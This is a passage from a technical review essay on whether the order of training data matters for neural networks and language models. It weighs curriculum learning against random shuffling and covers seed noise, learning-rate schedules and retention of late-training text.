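3. Later training builds on those representations and doesn't overwrite them.

All three are empirical claims, and each could hold for one model and fail for another. Catastrophic forgetting, for instance, counts against the third.

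The second is the most open to dispute, because it assumes that a model trained on shuffled data won't learn the simple patterns first. If it does, sorting the data duplicates what training would have done anyway.

### Rohde and Plaut's failed replication

Douglas Rohde and David Plaut argued that this is what happens. Their first experiments, described in the 1997 conference paper *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, used Elman's network design and nearly the same grammar. They compared two training schedules of 26 passes each. One used a corpus with 75% complex sentences throughout. The other spent five passes each on corpora with 0%, 25% and 50% complex sentences before moving to the 75% corpus.

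Rohde and Plaut also made some versions of the language more like English by restricting who could do what. For example, only people could walk something else, and it had to be a dog. In the most English-like version, these restrictions also linked every relative clause to the noun it described. They tested six versions of the language, with 20 runs for each combination of version and schedule, and compared the best 16 runs from each combination.

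Starting small did not beat starting with the full mixture in any of the six languages, and overall it did significantly worse. Its disadvantage grew as the restrictions applied to more of the relative clauses, but it also did particularly badly on the language with no such restrictions, which was the closest to Elman's. The networks that started with the full mixture had clearly learned the task, since their prediction error fell from 2.6 before training to between 0.02 and 0.09 on the three languages for which Rohde and Plaut give figures.

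Rohde and Plaut had used different training settings from Elman's, which might explain their different result. Elman used a learning rate of 0.1 and starting weights close to zero. Rohde and Plaut used a rate of 0.004, much larger starting weights, a different error measure and momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. So they ran the comparison again with settings like Elman's. Starting with the full mixture still did better, with a squared error of 0.088, against 0.107 for starting with simple sentences. But both errors were more than 20 times the 0.0042 they got with their own settings. This suggests that Elman's network failed on the full language because his settings trained it poorly, and that sentence order mattered less.

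Rohde and Plaut found one case where starting small helped. Every sentence in the final corpus was complex, and nothing in a relative clause depended on the main clause, not even whether a word was singular or plural. The error was 0.064 with simple sentences first and 0.105 without. The network had to remember the subject across words that gave no information about it. Rohde and Plaut argued that natural language is rarely like this, because the words in between usually contain clues. A recurrent network can learn the short-range patterns first and use them to learn the longer ones, without help from the data order. They added that a network trained on simple sentences develops representations that it later has to reorganise.

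Rohde and Plaut's fuller study, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), found that limited memory was also unnecessary and became a hindrance as the language grew more like English. According to *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (2023), Rohde and Plaut suggested that earlier researchers may have stopped training the complex-first networks too soon.

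### Where the dispute stands

Rohde and Plaut's results are good evidence that starting small is unnecessary for learning languages like Elman's. They don't show that it never helps, and later experiments with small networks have had mixed results.

In *On learning an interpreted language with recurrent models* (2018), an LSTM (a recurrent network with a more durable memory) reached 100% accuracy on one artificial language when training introduced complex examples gradually. With all the examples available from the start, it never got above 26%. Learning also suffered if complexity rose too quickly or too slowly.

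El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026), in *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, found that training on short sentences before long ones mostly hurt models' performance. They used 96 artificial languages, moved from three-word to eight-word sentences, and replayed a little of the earlier material in each stage. Average accuracy at distinguishing suitable verbs from unsuitable ones fell from 81% to 74% for a transformer, the design behind current language models, and from 77% to 63% for a simple recurrent network. The models also predicted short sentences worse, but this may be because the last stage consisted mainly of eight-word sentences. Results on longer sentences were mixed.

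The best-controlled evidence in favor comes from Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*. They asked 207 people to sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. A single feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two, the exceptions. Each schedule showed every bug the same number of times in total. The simple-first group saw no exceptions in the first block of trials, but exceptions made up half of the last block. At the end, 65% of this group had learned both the rule and the exceptions, compared with 44% of those who saw a constant mixture and 19% of those who saw the exceptions mostly at the start. Small networks trained on the same sequences ranked the same way, at 51%, 41% and 29%.

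Rubruck and colleagues then tested whether recency explained these results by retraining the networks with an identical balanced block at the end of every schedule. The simple-first advantage on exceptions shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points, so recency explains only part of it. The disadvantage of putting the exceptions first disappeared.

Their explanation differs from Elman's. Networks trained on a constant mixture also learned the simple rule first, as Rohde and Plaut would expect, but many then got stuck on it because they had stopped representing the features that identify the exceptions. Introducing the exceptions gradually helped networks recover those features. If this is right, the curriculum should help more when there is more to unlearn. Consistent with this, the gain on exceptions was 5.1 points for networks that had previously learned a one-feature rule and 1.8 points for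 those that had learned a two-feature rule.

Simple-first order did help here, but the networks partly had to overcome the simple rule, whereas Elman saw simple patterns as the basis for learning complex ones. It is also uncertain how far the result extends. The networks had only 32 hidden units, and Rubruck and colleagues added noise to them partly because earlier work suggested that curricula help under those conditions. They also write that curricula do not reliably help deep networks.

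### Why the view persists

Researchers still justify curricula by appealing to how people learn. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, contrast shuffled pretraining with humans, "who learn progressively from simple to complex concepts". They also cite Bengio and colleagues (2009) for a strict sort from easy to hard, which doesn't meet that paper's definition of a curriculum. *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025) appeals to both Newport and Elman. *Level Up* (2026) also appeals to human learning, but lists several negative results from machine learning.

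Curricula may look effective partly because they often help early in a run. Weinshall (2018) found that a curriculum always sped up learning, especially at the start, but improved the final result only sometimes, mainly when the task was hard or the network was small. Researchers who stop training early or use only small networks will therefore tend to see a benefit.

The closest human counterpart to pretraining is learning a first language, which supports a curriculum less well than schooling does. School lessons go from simple to complex, but the speech children hear mixes simple and complex sentences from the beginning, as Elman noted in 1993, even though the sentences they produce start simple and grow more complex. A child who picks up simple patterns first from mixed speech is doing what Rohde and Plaut's networks did when trained on the full language. The human case therefore supports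 shuffled data at least as well as it supports a curriculum.

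## The case that random order is hard to beat

People who favor shuffling extend Rohde and Plaut's argument to large language models, which also seem to learn simple patterns first from mixed data. They attribute most reported gains from special orderings to luck, because training results vary from run to run and researchers tend to report the best of several attempts.

### Models learn skills in a similar order

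In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, skills emerge in a stable order during pretraining, the parts of a skill emerge before the whole, and the order is much the same across models. They tested it on ten models with 410 million to 13 billion weights, whose developers had published checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

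The test used 91 small tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as putting "run" into its "-ing" form or writing a word in capitals. The other 38 combined simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". Liu and colleagues counted a skill as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the model got more than 80% of the answers exactly right.

The models learned to copy a string first, then to change the case of letters, then to produce plurals and "-ing" forms, then to translate. They learned multi-step arithmetic and harder combinations late. To compare two models, Liu and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the skills emerge in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models and was never below 0.64. Two models of the same size, one trained mainly on ordinary language and the other on much more code, had a correlation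 of 0.87.

Combinations emerged no earlier than any of their parts in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the combination emerged before one part, and in three it emerged before both.

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combination would rise during training without testing the model on that combination. They recorded the model's internal activity while it did each task correctly, then based the prediction on the learning curves of tasks with similar activity. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model. Predictions based on simple tasks alone were much less accurate, so knowing when a model learns the simple tasks is not enough to predict when it will combine them.

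The agreement between models depends on how one defines emergence. When Liu and colleagues instead used the point where a model reached half of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair of models it was 0.09. They think this definition is misleading, because a weak model can reach half of a poor best score without being able to do the task. Their objection is reasonable, but their preferred definition treats all the skills a model never learned as tied for last place, which raises the correlation when the same tasks are too hard for every model.

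*From Next-Token to Mathematics* (Mishra, Poesia and Goodman, 2024) found that models learn mathematical skills in an order that correlates with the order in which schools teach them, even though the training data is in random order.

Changing the shuffle doesn't seem to affect the general course of learning. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million weights. Each run had its own starting weights and shuffle. At every size, the models began to beat random guessing after about 1,000 updates, and only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Individual answers were less stable, with agreement between runs at only about 0.5 by the end of training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

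Deliberate orderings may not change the course of learning much either. Elgaar and Amiri tracked weight statistics in 14-million-parameter models trained on shuffled text or on one of their three curricula. The models went through the same sequence of phases under all four orderings, and the curricula changed only how long each phase lasted.

These results weaken the argument for curricula, which assumes that a random sample is a poor source of simple patterns early on. But they don't show that the order in which models learn on their own is the best one, or that a curriculum couldn't speed up learning in that order. The shared order may also come partly from the data. Repeated strings are common in almost any corpus, for example, so any model gets a lot of early practice at copying.

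### The evidence from image classifiers

The best-known experiments in favor of shuffling are older and used images. Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 image classifiers, mostly on small photographs sorted into 10 or 100 categories. They first recorded when each network started classifying each image correctly for good. Under ordinary shuffled training, similar networks learned the images in a similar order.

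They then tried to change that order. Presenting easy images first made little difference to it. Presenting hard images first led the networks to learn hard images sooner, but had no clear effect on final accuracy. Curriculum, anti-curriculum and random-curriculum training all did about equally well. Many of the schedules beat the average shuffled run, but none significantly beat a fairer baseline, the best of 180 shuffled averages.

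Curricula did help in two cases, one of which was short training. Wu and colleagues normally trained for 35,200 updates, or 100 passes through the data. When they trained for only 1,760 or 352 updates, easy-to-hard order beat shuffling, and by more in the shorter runs. At 352 updates the random-curriculum control also beat ordinary shuffling, so part of the gain came from starting with a small set of images, whether or not they were easy.

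This exception matters because 352 updates is about one pass through the data, and large language models are also trained on most of their data only once. Wu and colleagues chose short training partly to imitate this. But the comparison is loose, because a classifier has barely started learning after 352 updates, whereas Olmo 3's main training stage lasts about 1.4 million updates.

The other case was mislabelled data. When Wu and colleagues scrambled the labels on 20% to 80% of the images, curricula beat random order by a wide margin. At the 20% and 60% noise levels, however, the best schedules never used the mislabelled images. Those gains came from selecting data rather than ordering it, so a developer could get them by filtering out the mislabelled images and shuffling the rest.

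### A student for whom order makes no difference

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, ask what a learner would have to be like for order not to matter. They imagine a student with two textbooks, and make three assumptions:

- **Patience:** the student can reread the books until nothing changes.
- **Coherence:** the books never contradict each other.
- **Room:** the student never has to forget one thing to remember another.

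Such a student ends up knowing the same things whether they read one book and then the other, alternate chapters, or shuffle all the pages together, and only the amount of material affects what they learn.

Changing the earlier one-weight example shows why coherence matters. In that example, the two texts pulled the weight in opposite directions. Suppose instead that the loss on both texts is lowest at 1, with gradients w − 1 for A and 3(w − 1) for B. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.1 and then 0.37, while training on B and then A moves it to 0.3 and then 0.37. With more training, the weight approaches 1 in either order.

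With many weights, it also matters whether the two skills overlap. Chen and colleagues work this out for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Let δ be the starting error, meaning the difference between the starting weights and weights that would solve both skills. Let P_A pick out the part of an error that examples of skill A can correct, and P_B the same for skill B. Training on A until nothing changes leaves (I − P_A)δ, where I stands for the whole error. Training on B after that leaves (I − P_B)(I − P_A)δ. Subtracting the result for the opposite order gives

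error(A then B) − error(B then A) = (P_B P_A − P_A P_B) δ

The difference between the two orders is zero if the skills correct entirely separate parts of the error, or if one skill corrects everything the other does. If they partly overlap, some difference can remain after one round of training on each, but repeated training on both skills will eventually remove it.

Real training breaks all three assumptions to some degree. Pretraining usually goes through the data only once, web pages contradict each other, and catastrophic forgetting shows that a model's room is limited. Language models are not linear either, and Chen and colleagues report that the theory failed when they used it to predict where effects would appear. The theorem gives a reason order might make little difference, but only experiments can show whether order matters in practice.

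### How noise produces a winner

Suppose a researcher tries six orderings that all have a true accuracy of 0.50, and seed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 shifts each result. The six results might be 0.478, 0.487, 0.495, 0.503, 0.512 and 0.529. Noise alone would then make the best ordering appear to beat the worst by 0.051.

We should expect that gap from noise alone. For six results with normally distributed noise, the average distance between the highest and the lowest is 2.53 standard deviations, which here is 2.53 × 0.02, or about 0.05. With 20 orderings it grows to about 0.075, and with 100 to about 0.10. The more orderings a researcher tries, the more impressive the winner therefore looks, even when every ordering is equally good.

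If all six orderings are equally good, repeating the search will produce the same winner only one time in six. Of any two orderings, the one that did better the first time has an even chance of doing worse the second time.

Seed noise in language models is large enough to matter. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes a team that compared fine-tuning recipes on a 1,000-question benchmark, where the usual error bar is about ±3.4 percentage points. When the team changed only the seed, the variation was roughly twice as large. The team concluded that it had been reporting differences too small for its method to detect.

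Pretraining results vary too. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that a small model's final loss has a standard deviation of 0.0072 when only the shuffle changes. By the same arithmetic as above, the best and worst of six random shuffles would differ by about 0.018. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), benchmark scores for models with 1.3 billion weights differed widely between seeds, even when the data order stayed fixed and only the starting weights changed.

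Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the noise. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes three runs of a model with 1.6 billion weights that differed only in the last tenth of their training text. On one benchmark the scores ranged from 63.1 to 64.8, but the averages over ten benchmarks were 55.5, 55.6 and 55.7. Runs that didn't share the first 90% of their training would probably vary more. Still, a small difference in an average score can be meaningful.

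### An order effect that disappeared

As part of a study of 761 fine-tuning runs, Chen and colleagues looked for order effects in 12 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights, trained on competition mathematics problems. In the main test of order, one copy of a model with 7 billion weights trained on one topic and then another, and a second copy trained on the same topics in reverse order. Each topic had 622 problems, and each copy went through them three times. A copy's score was the sum of its accuracies on the two topics, averaged over three seeds.

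They tested every pairing of four topics and later repeated the whole procedure. A positive number in the table means the model did better when the first-named topic came first.

| Topics | First run | Repeat runs |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra, combinatorics | −0.062 | +0.010, −0.015 |
| Algebra, geometry | −0.033 | −0.021 |
| Calculus, combinatorics | −0.013 | −0.001 |
| Geometry, combinatorics | +0.009 | −0.008 |
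| Calculus, geometry | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| Algebra, calculus | +0.002 | +0.006 |

The largest effect in the first run was 0.062, or about three percentage points of accuracy per topic. This was larger than 0.054, the smallest difference that this design should detect 80% of the time, so a researcher who stopped there could have reported that combinatorics should come before algebra. In the first repeat, the effect was 0.010 in the opposite direction. In the second, it was 0.015 in the original direction, about a quarter of its original size.

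Using three seeds did not prevent the mistake. The variation among seeds implied a standard error of about 0.019, but the three results for algebra and combinatorics had a standard deviation of 0.036. The other pairs typically varied by only about 0.008. The largest result in a search therefore tends to come from one of the noisiest comparisons, and an error bar based on a typical comparison will be too small for it.

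Chen and colleagues also found that a comparison of orderings can mislead when the stages contain different amounts of data. Their original data had 962 algebra problems and 622 calculus problems, so reversing the order also changed the length of the final stage. The order that did better with these unequal amounts did worse when they equalised them.

The result can also depend on when training stops, so two careful studies that stopped at different points could reach opposite conclusions. In all four pairs that Chen and colleagues followed through training, the better order changed at least once. For algebra and combinatorics, the difference was +0.112 at one point and −0.116 later, before it shrank to within the noise. Every seed showed the same early reversals, so order had a real but temporary effect here.

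### What advocates of curricula can reply

An effect that is too small to detect may still exist. In the table, geometry before algebra did better both times, by an average of 0.027. That may be chance, but it could also be a real gain of about one percentage point per topic. Chen and colleagues estimate that measuring their noisiest pair to within 0.019 would take about four independent repeats of each order, or 12 training runs per order. Few researchers do that many runs, but a developer who already knew the better order could use it without repeating them.

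The experiment also covers only fine-tuning on mathematics problems with a single correct answer, not pretraining, code, conversation or reinforcement learning. It mainly tested which of two topics should come first, rather than the effect of sorting all the examples by difficulty. The same study found clear effects from mixing topics and from data that contradicts itself, so it doesn't show that every way of arranging data is equally good.

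A more serious objection is that the negative result comes from fairly heavy training. Chen and colleagues also ran a lighter version, with one pass through the problems and a lower learning rate. Teaching algebra before calculus was then better by 0.074, compared with 0.002 in the first run of the longer training. All six differences favored the order they describe as prerequisites first, though some were within the noise. They repeated the lighter test for algebra and combinatorics, and this time the advantage held up, at 0.078 and then 0.067.

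A teacher would predict that pattern, and it fits the finding that curricula help image classifiers when training is short. But on three of the four topics, the lighter training left the models less accurate than before fine-tuning, so the comparison may show only which order lowers accuracy less. The advantage would be more convincing if it appeared in a short run that improved the model.

Some direct evidence also counts against shuffling. Zhang and colleagues took the data that three of their curricula had used up to each curriculum's best point, shuffled it and trained again. The curriculum versions still did better. *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (2025), which averaged results over 15 seeds of a very small model, found no significant gain over random order from three automatic difficulty metrics. Starting with text written in simple language did help, but it also took more updates than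 the shuffled baseline, so order may not explain the whole gain.

Random order might also be less reliable than a curriculum, even where its best results are as good. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) compares orderings for a model that writes code for neural networks. At most stages, the best score under random order was about as high as under the curriculum. But scores varied more from one pass to the next, and after one pass none of the model's 15 attempts worked. This is weak evidence because there were so few attempts per pass, but Elgaar and Amiri's much longer pretraining runs give better support. In their smaller models, the loss under random order began to rise late in training, with signs of instability that the curricula avoided. The difference had largely disappeared by 410 million weights.

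## The case that order works through the optimiser

A third group of researchers accepts that order can change a model, but attributes the change to the mechanics of training. A document's effect depends on the optimiser's step size when the document appears, how noisy the gradients are at that stage, and how much training follows. Theories of teaching describe none of these factors, so if this view is right, they can predict a good order only by coincidence.

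### How a falling learning rate discounts late text

A document that arrives when the learning rate is low moves the weights less. Suppose the rate falls in a straight line from η to zero. After a fraction t of the run it is η(1 − t), and these steps sum to η/2 if the whole run counts as 1. The last tenth of the run contributes

∫ η(1 − t) dt, from t = 0.9 to t = 1, = 0.005η

or 1% of the total. At a constant rate it would contribute 10%. If a model read the six cooking and astronomy documents from easy to hard under this schedule, and all six had the same length, the toast recipe would get 31% of the summed step size and the paper on orbital resonance 3%.

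Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, argue that this discount has hidden the benefit of ordered data. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens of web text, sorted by quality rather than difficulty. A classifier scored each page by how closely it resembled sources such as example instructions and popular posts on a forum for simple explanations. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks. A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve over the whole run.

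| Learning-rate schedule | Shuffled | Rising quality | Falling quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 47.80 | 49.37 | 45.79 |
| Cosine | 49.13 | 49.73 | 47.63 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.56 | 50.34 | Not given |

Data sorted by rising quality beat shuffled data by 1.57 points at a constant learning rate and by 0.60 under the cosine schedule, but lost by 0.22 under warmup-stable-decay. It is odd that more of the gain remained under the cosine schedule, which decays for longer. The results for loss on held-out text are more consistent. Luo and colleagues varied the length of the decay from zero to 37% of the run, and also varied the final learning rate. The advantage of sorted data shrank as the decay got longer or the final rate got lower.

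Sorted data at a constant learning rate still did worse than shuffled data with a good decay, because small steps at the end average out the noise in the gradients. To remove this noise without wasting the best text, Luo and colleagues propose either stopping the decay at about a third of the peak rate or keeping the rate constant and averaging the weights from the last six checkpoints. With averaging, sorted data scored 50.95 and shuffled data 49.94. In a simulated midtraining run of 29 billion tokens of ordinary web text followed by 5 billion of better text, sorting and averaging together gained 1.20 points over the standard recipe. Adding a moderate decay raised the gain to about 1.7.

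The tables give one score per configuration, with no spread across seeds, so the difference between 50.95 and the best standard result of 50.56 could be noise. The advantage shrinks steadily as decay increases, which is better evidence than any single score. This pattern may also explain some earlier disappointing results, since many curriculum studies, including the 200-model pretraining study by Zhang and colleagues, used cosine schedules.

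These experiments are weaker evidence about learning in steps. The held-out text was the 100,000 highest-scoring documents, so the rising order ended on the text most like the test. Bengio and colleagues' experiment with shapes had the same ambiguity. One result suggests the earlier order mattered too. With averaging, sorting only the final phase of the imitation midtraining run gained nothing over the standard recipe, while sorting both phases gained the full 1.20 points. Luo and colleagues suggest that sorting puts the worst pages early enough for the model to forget them.

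### When the better order depends on the schedule

A more direct test keeps the same set of data orders and changes only the learning-rate schedule. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs. The main model had 630 million weights and had already been trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It was then trained on another 21 billion tokens, of which mathematics made up a tenth, a quarter or nearly half. Some runs kept all the mathematics for the end, and others introduced it earlier, mixed with web text.

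Introducing the mathematics earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate decayed throughout this phase, but keeping it all for the end was better when the rate was constant. The ranking reversed in this way for all three amounts of mathematics and in a larger model of a different design. The texts and the starting model were the same in both conditions, so prerequisites and readiness can't easily explain the reversal.

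The best results came from introducing the mathematics while the learning rate was high and lowering the rate much later. In all 19 sets of runs that tested this, the best decay took up only the last 10% to 40% of the period that included mathematics. A smaller comparison in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) supports this. Adding more curated text in the last tenth of training helped under warmup-stable-decay but slightly lowered the score under a cosine schedule. The developers conjecture that the model needs time to adapt to new text and that the learning rate under the cosine schedule was by then too low for it to do so.

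Gradient noise gives a separate reason for putting good text late. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, model good text as text with less random error in it. In their simplified model, the error at the end of a run of length T is roughly

T^(−s) + η ∫ K(T − t) · σ²(t) / b(t) dt

The first term is what the model hasn't learned yet, and s measures how easy the problem is. The second is accumulated noise, where σ² is the noise in the text at time t and b is the batch size. The function K gets smaller further from the end of training, because later updates reduce the effect of earlier noise. With a constant batch size, clean text is therefore most useful at the end. But if the batch size grows in a particular way, it makes no difference where the clean text goes.

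Zhu and colleagues turned the theory into a midtraining schedule that cuts the batch size when the good text arrives and raises it again at the end. A model with 15 billion weights scored 1.70 points higher with this schedule than with warmup-stable-decay. Changing the batch size therefore gained about as much as Luo and colleagues did in their best case. There is also some evidence that decay is harmful even with ordinary data. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that models pretrained without any decay were better after fine-tuning.

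### Which parts of training a model retains

Step size is only part of the explanation, because later updates also overwrite earlier ones. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured the two effects together. They froze a trained model's weights and computed its loss on every batch it had trained on, in the original order. The model did about as badly on the earliest batches as on text it had never seen. On later batches the loss fell to a low point, which marks the text the model retained best, and often rose again before the end.

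Most developers use an optimiser called AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Bergsma and colleagues use this to write the contribution of update i to the final weights as

c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_(i+1) λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

where λ sets the amount of shrinking and T is the last update. A later update has fewer shrinking factors after it. But if the learning rate is falling, it also has a smaller η_i, so the largest contribution can come before the end. They added a correction for the fact that early gradients belong to a model that has since changed. After fitting the correction on models with 111 million weights, they could predict the shape of the curve for models up to 30 times larger, with a correlation of about 0.98.

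One test of whether retention shows where to put good text used ten models with 610 million weights, each trained on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens rich in code. Each model read the code-rich text in a different tenth of the run, and the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The best place for the code was before the drop, where the retention curve was lowest. A developer looking at the ordinary training loss might instead have saved the code for after the drop, when the loss fell quickly. The lowest point of the retention curve also matched the best tenth under two other learning-rate schedules.

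The same reasoning explains a puzzling result from Meta's Llama 3 models. Ending training with mathematics practice problems helped the 8-billion-weight model but not the 405-billion-weight one. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model was trained on these problems for about three updates, while its learning rate fell from an already tiny value to zero, so it could hardly have learned anything from them.

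They also continued training a finished model with 3.9 billion weights and inserted a block of mathematics either halfway through the extra training or at the end. Inserting it halfway worked better at all three learning rates they tried, although the effects were small because the block made up only 0.14% of all training. *Straight to Zero* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, warned that the very end of a run may be a poor place for the best text.

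Of the explanations so far, this one comes closest to a real prediction, because a developer can compute the retention curve before the run. However, the main placement tests used measured curves. The theory also only covers where to put text that someone has already judged valuable, and gives no reason to sort the rest by difficulty.

### Less noise, but mainly in small models

Sorting can also change how noisy the gradients are. Elgaar and Amiri measured this with the gradient noise scale,

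B = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖²

which is the total variance of the gradient from batch to batch, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. A high value means that different batches push the weights in very different directions. They compared random order with three sorts of the same text, based on the age at which people learn its words, how common the words are and how varied the verbs are. The models had 14 to 410 million weights, and each read 300 billion tokens.

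Random order produced noisier gradients in models with 14 to 70 million weights, but the difference was small and inconsistent in models with 160 million or more. In models of up to 160 million weights, the late instability under random order coincided with a few patterns coming to dominate the output layer. Elgaar and Amiri interpreted this as a sign that the layer had run out of capacity. Two runs at a billion weights, comparing random order with the verb sort, fit the trend towards smaller differences in larger models. The orderings also looked alike in runs of 10 to 60 billion tokens, so the benefits over random order appeared only when small models trained for a very long time.

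The reverse-order control only partly supports an explanation based on difficulty. Sorting from varied verbs to repetitive ones lost much of the accuracy gain, so direction mattered. But the output layer still ended in much better condition than under random order, so some of the stability seems to come from sorting itself, regardless of direction.

These orderings also differ from what a teacher would call simple to complex. The word-frequency curriculum starts with text full of rare words, because such text, including code, can be easy for a model to predict. Its results therefore can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source. On a grammar test of phrases such as "at least" and "at most", models trained with this curriculum scored on average about 14 points below those trained in random order. Elgaar and Amiri suggest that the early code may have displaced ordinary sentences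 that show how such phrases work.

### Sorting by influence

If what is easy for a model differs from what a teacher would consider easy, one response is to use a model to rank the text. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on text in random order. They then scored each document by how closely the direction of its gradient matched that of the average gradient, so typical documents scored higher than outliers. They used the scores to design ten curricula and trained small RoBERTa and Llama models on 10 million words that included children's speech, dialogue and books.

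The largest gains over random order were 12.42 percentage points for RoBERTa and 4.62 for Llama. The RoBERTa gain came from a method that dropped the least influential half of the documents in each pass and shuffled the rest, so it is a result about selection, not order. It also depends on a weak baseline, since RoBERTa scored only 46.6% in random order on that dataset, against 54.1% for Llama, and nearly every curriculum improved its score. Schoenegger and colleagues trained only one random-order model of each type on each dataset, so a poor run would make every alternative look good.

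The 4.62 came from ordering the documents from outliers to typical ones. Influential documents tended to be slightly easier by ordinary measures such as vocabulary, so this curriculum ran, if anything, from hard to easy. Neither direction was consistently better across all the experiments. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that sorting may help by putting similar documents in the same batch, and that their success may come from training dynamics "rather than increased developmental plausibility".

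A hand-designed curriculum that moved from children's speech to written English raised RoBERTa's score by 11.77 points on one dataset. But gradual curricula like this one did worse overall than those that covered all the text in every pass, and two of the gradual curricula based on influence lowered Llama's score by 3 to 5 points.

### Two orderings that revisit earlier material

Sorting everything has costs of its own. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, found that a model trained on text sorted from low to high scores first got better at predicting the lowest-scoring tenth, and then got worse in the second half of the run. They designed two orderings that keep the overall rise but go back over the middle. For 12 documents with scores from 1 to 12, the patterns would be:

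| Ordering | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plain sort | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10 11 12 |
| Stair (STR) | 1 2 3 4 7 5 8 6 9 10 11 12 |
| Saw (SAW) | 1 2 3 4 7 8 5 6 9 10 11 12 |

The saw version reverses every other pass through the middle, which avoids the sudden drops in score where Dai and colleagues had seen gradients spike. They can also shuffle documents within small windows to make each batch more varied.

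Models with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 50 billion tokens of educational web text, had an average benchmark score of 47.72 with random order, 49.85 with the stair ordering and 50.11 with the saw ordering. Both orderings also beat random order on a second dataset and at three smaller model sizes. Dai and colleagues chose the settings on a small model and reused them for the larger runs, which makes the gains more credible than if they had picked the best settings at every size.

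Their smaller tests suggest that much of the benefit comes from the end of the run. A model with 160 million weights scored 37.09 with the data in random order and 37.61 with a full sort. It scored 37.53, most of the gain, when only the best-scoring tenth was saved for the end and the rest was shuffled. With the best tenth first, it scored 37.10, about the same as random order.

The benefit of revisiting may depend on the learning rate. Luo and colleagues tested a related method, which splits the data into three parts and sorts each one. At a low peak learning rate, it scored 39.22, compared with 38.75 for shuffling. At a peak rate 30 times higher, where all the models did much better, it scored 44.77, compared with 45.13 for shuffling. Luo and colleagues suspect that this kind of ordering compensates for a badly chosen learning rate. They didn't test the stair or the saw, which revisit only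 part of the data.

### Saving the best text for last

Many developers already put their best text at the end of training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a final phase that uses only high-value text while the learning rate decays. The developers dropped the lower-quality web pages and increased the share of skill-oriented text, including about a trillion tokens of code and 330 billion of mathematics. Developers face the same choice of timing for text meant to shape a model's values.

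Developers lower the learning rate at different times. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages of midtraining, in which the rate stays constant for the first two and decays to zero in the third. This schedule is close to what the 250-run study recommends. The order within the final mix may still be random. OLMo 2's developers, like Olmo 3's, averaged models trained on different shuffles of that mix, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

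Reports like these can't show why the practice works, for the same reason that Olmo 3's midtraining can't. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil model, acknowledges this problem in the model's training run.

No theory of teaching covered earlier predicted that saving the best data for the end of training would help. Cognitive load theory and mastery learning order material by complexity and prerequisites, not by quality. Spacing would spread the best material through the course.

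Defenders of the analogy could reply that people also become less adaptable with age, much as a model's learning rate falls. Elman's network became harder to change as it trained, and he thought this gave early experience special influence. But by that comparison, the most important text should come early. This is the opposite of common practice, though it fits the finding that good text should come earlier when the learning rate decays throughout training. However, a developer can change the learning-rate schedule, whereas a teacher cannot control how a child's adaptability declines.

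The best reply from defenders of the teaching theories is that good text is often hard. Textbooks, proofs and well-written code require a lot of background knowledge, so a model may need to learn ordinary language first. Zhu and colleagues mention a similar intuition, that a model can make better use of good data once it has "sufficient capacity to exploit it". If so, saving the best text for last is in effect an easy-to-hard curriculum, which mastery learning predicted in a general way.

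This reply could explain why good text shouldn't come first, but it doesn't easily explain what happens at the end of training. A model knows at least as much at the end as it did a little earlier, yet Bergsma and colleagues got better results by placing good text before the learning rate dropped. Readiness and retention predict the same result at the beginning of training, so these experiments can't separate them. A researcher could separate them by using a learning rate that rises and falls several times, then comparing an early and a late point with the same predicted retention. If difficult text still worked better at the later point, and easy text did not, the result would support the teaching explanation, because the optimiser couldn't account for the difference.

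## Does easy-to-hard order help in pretraining?

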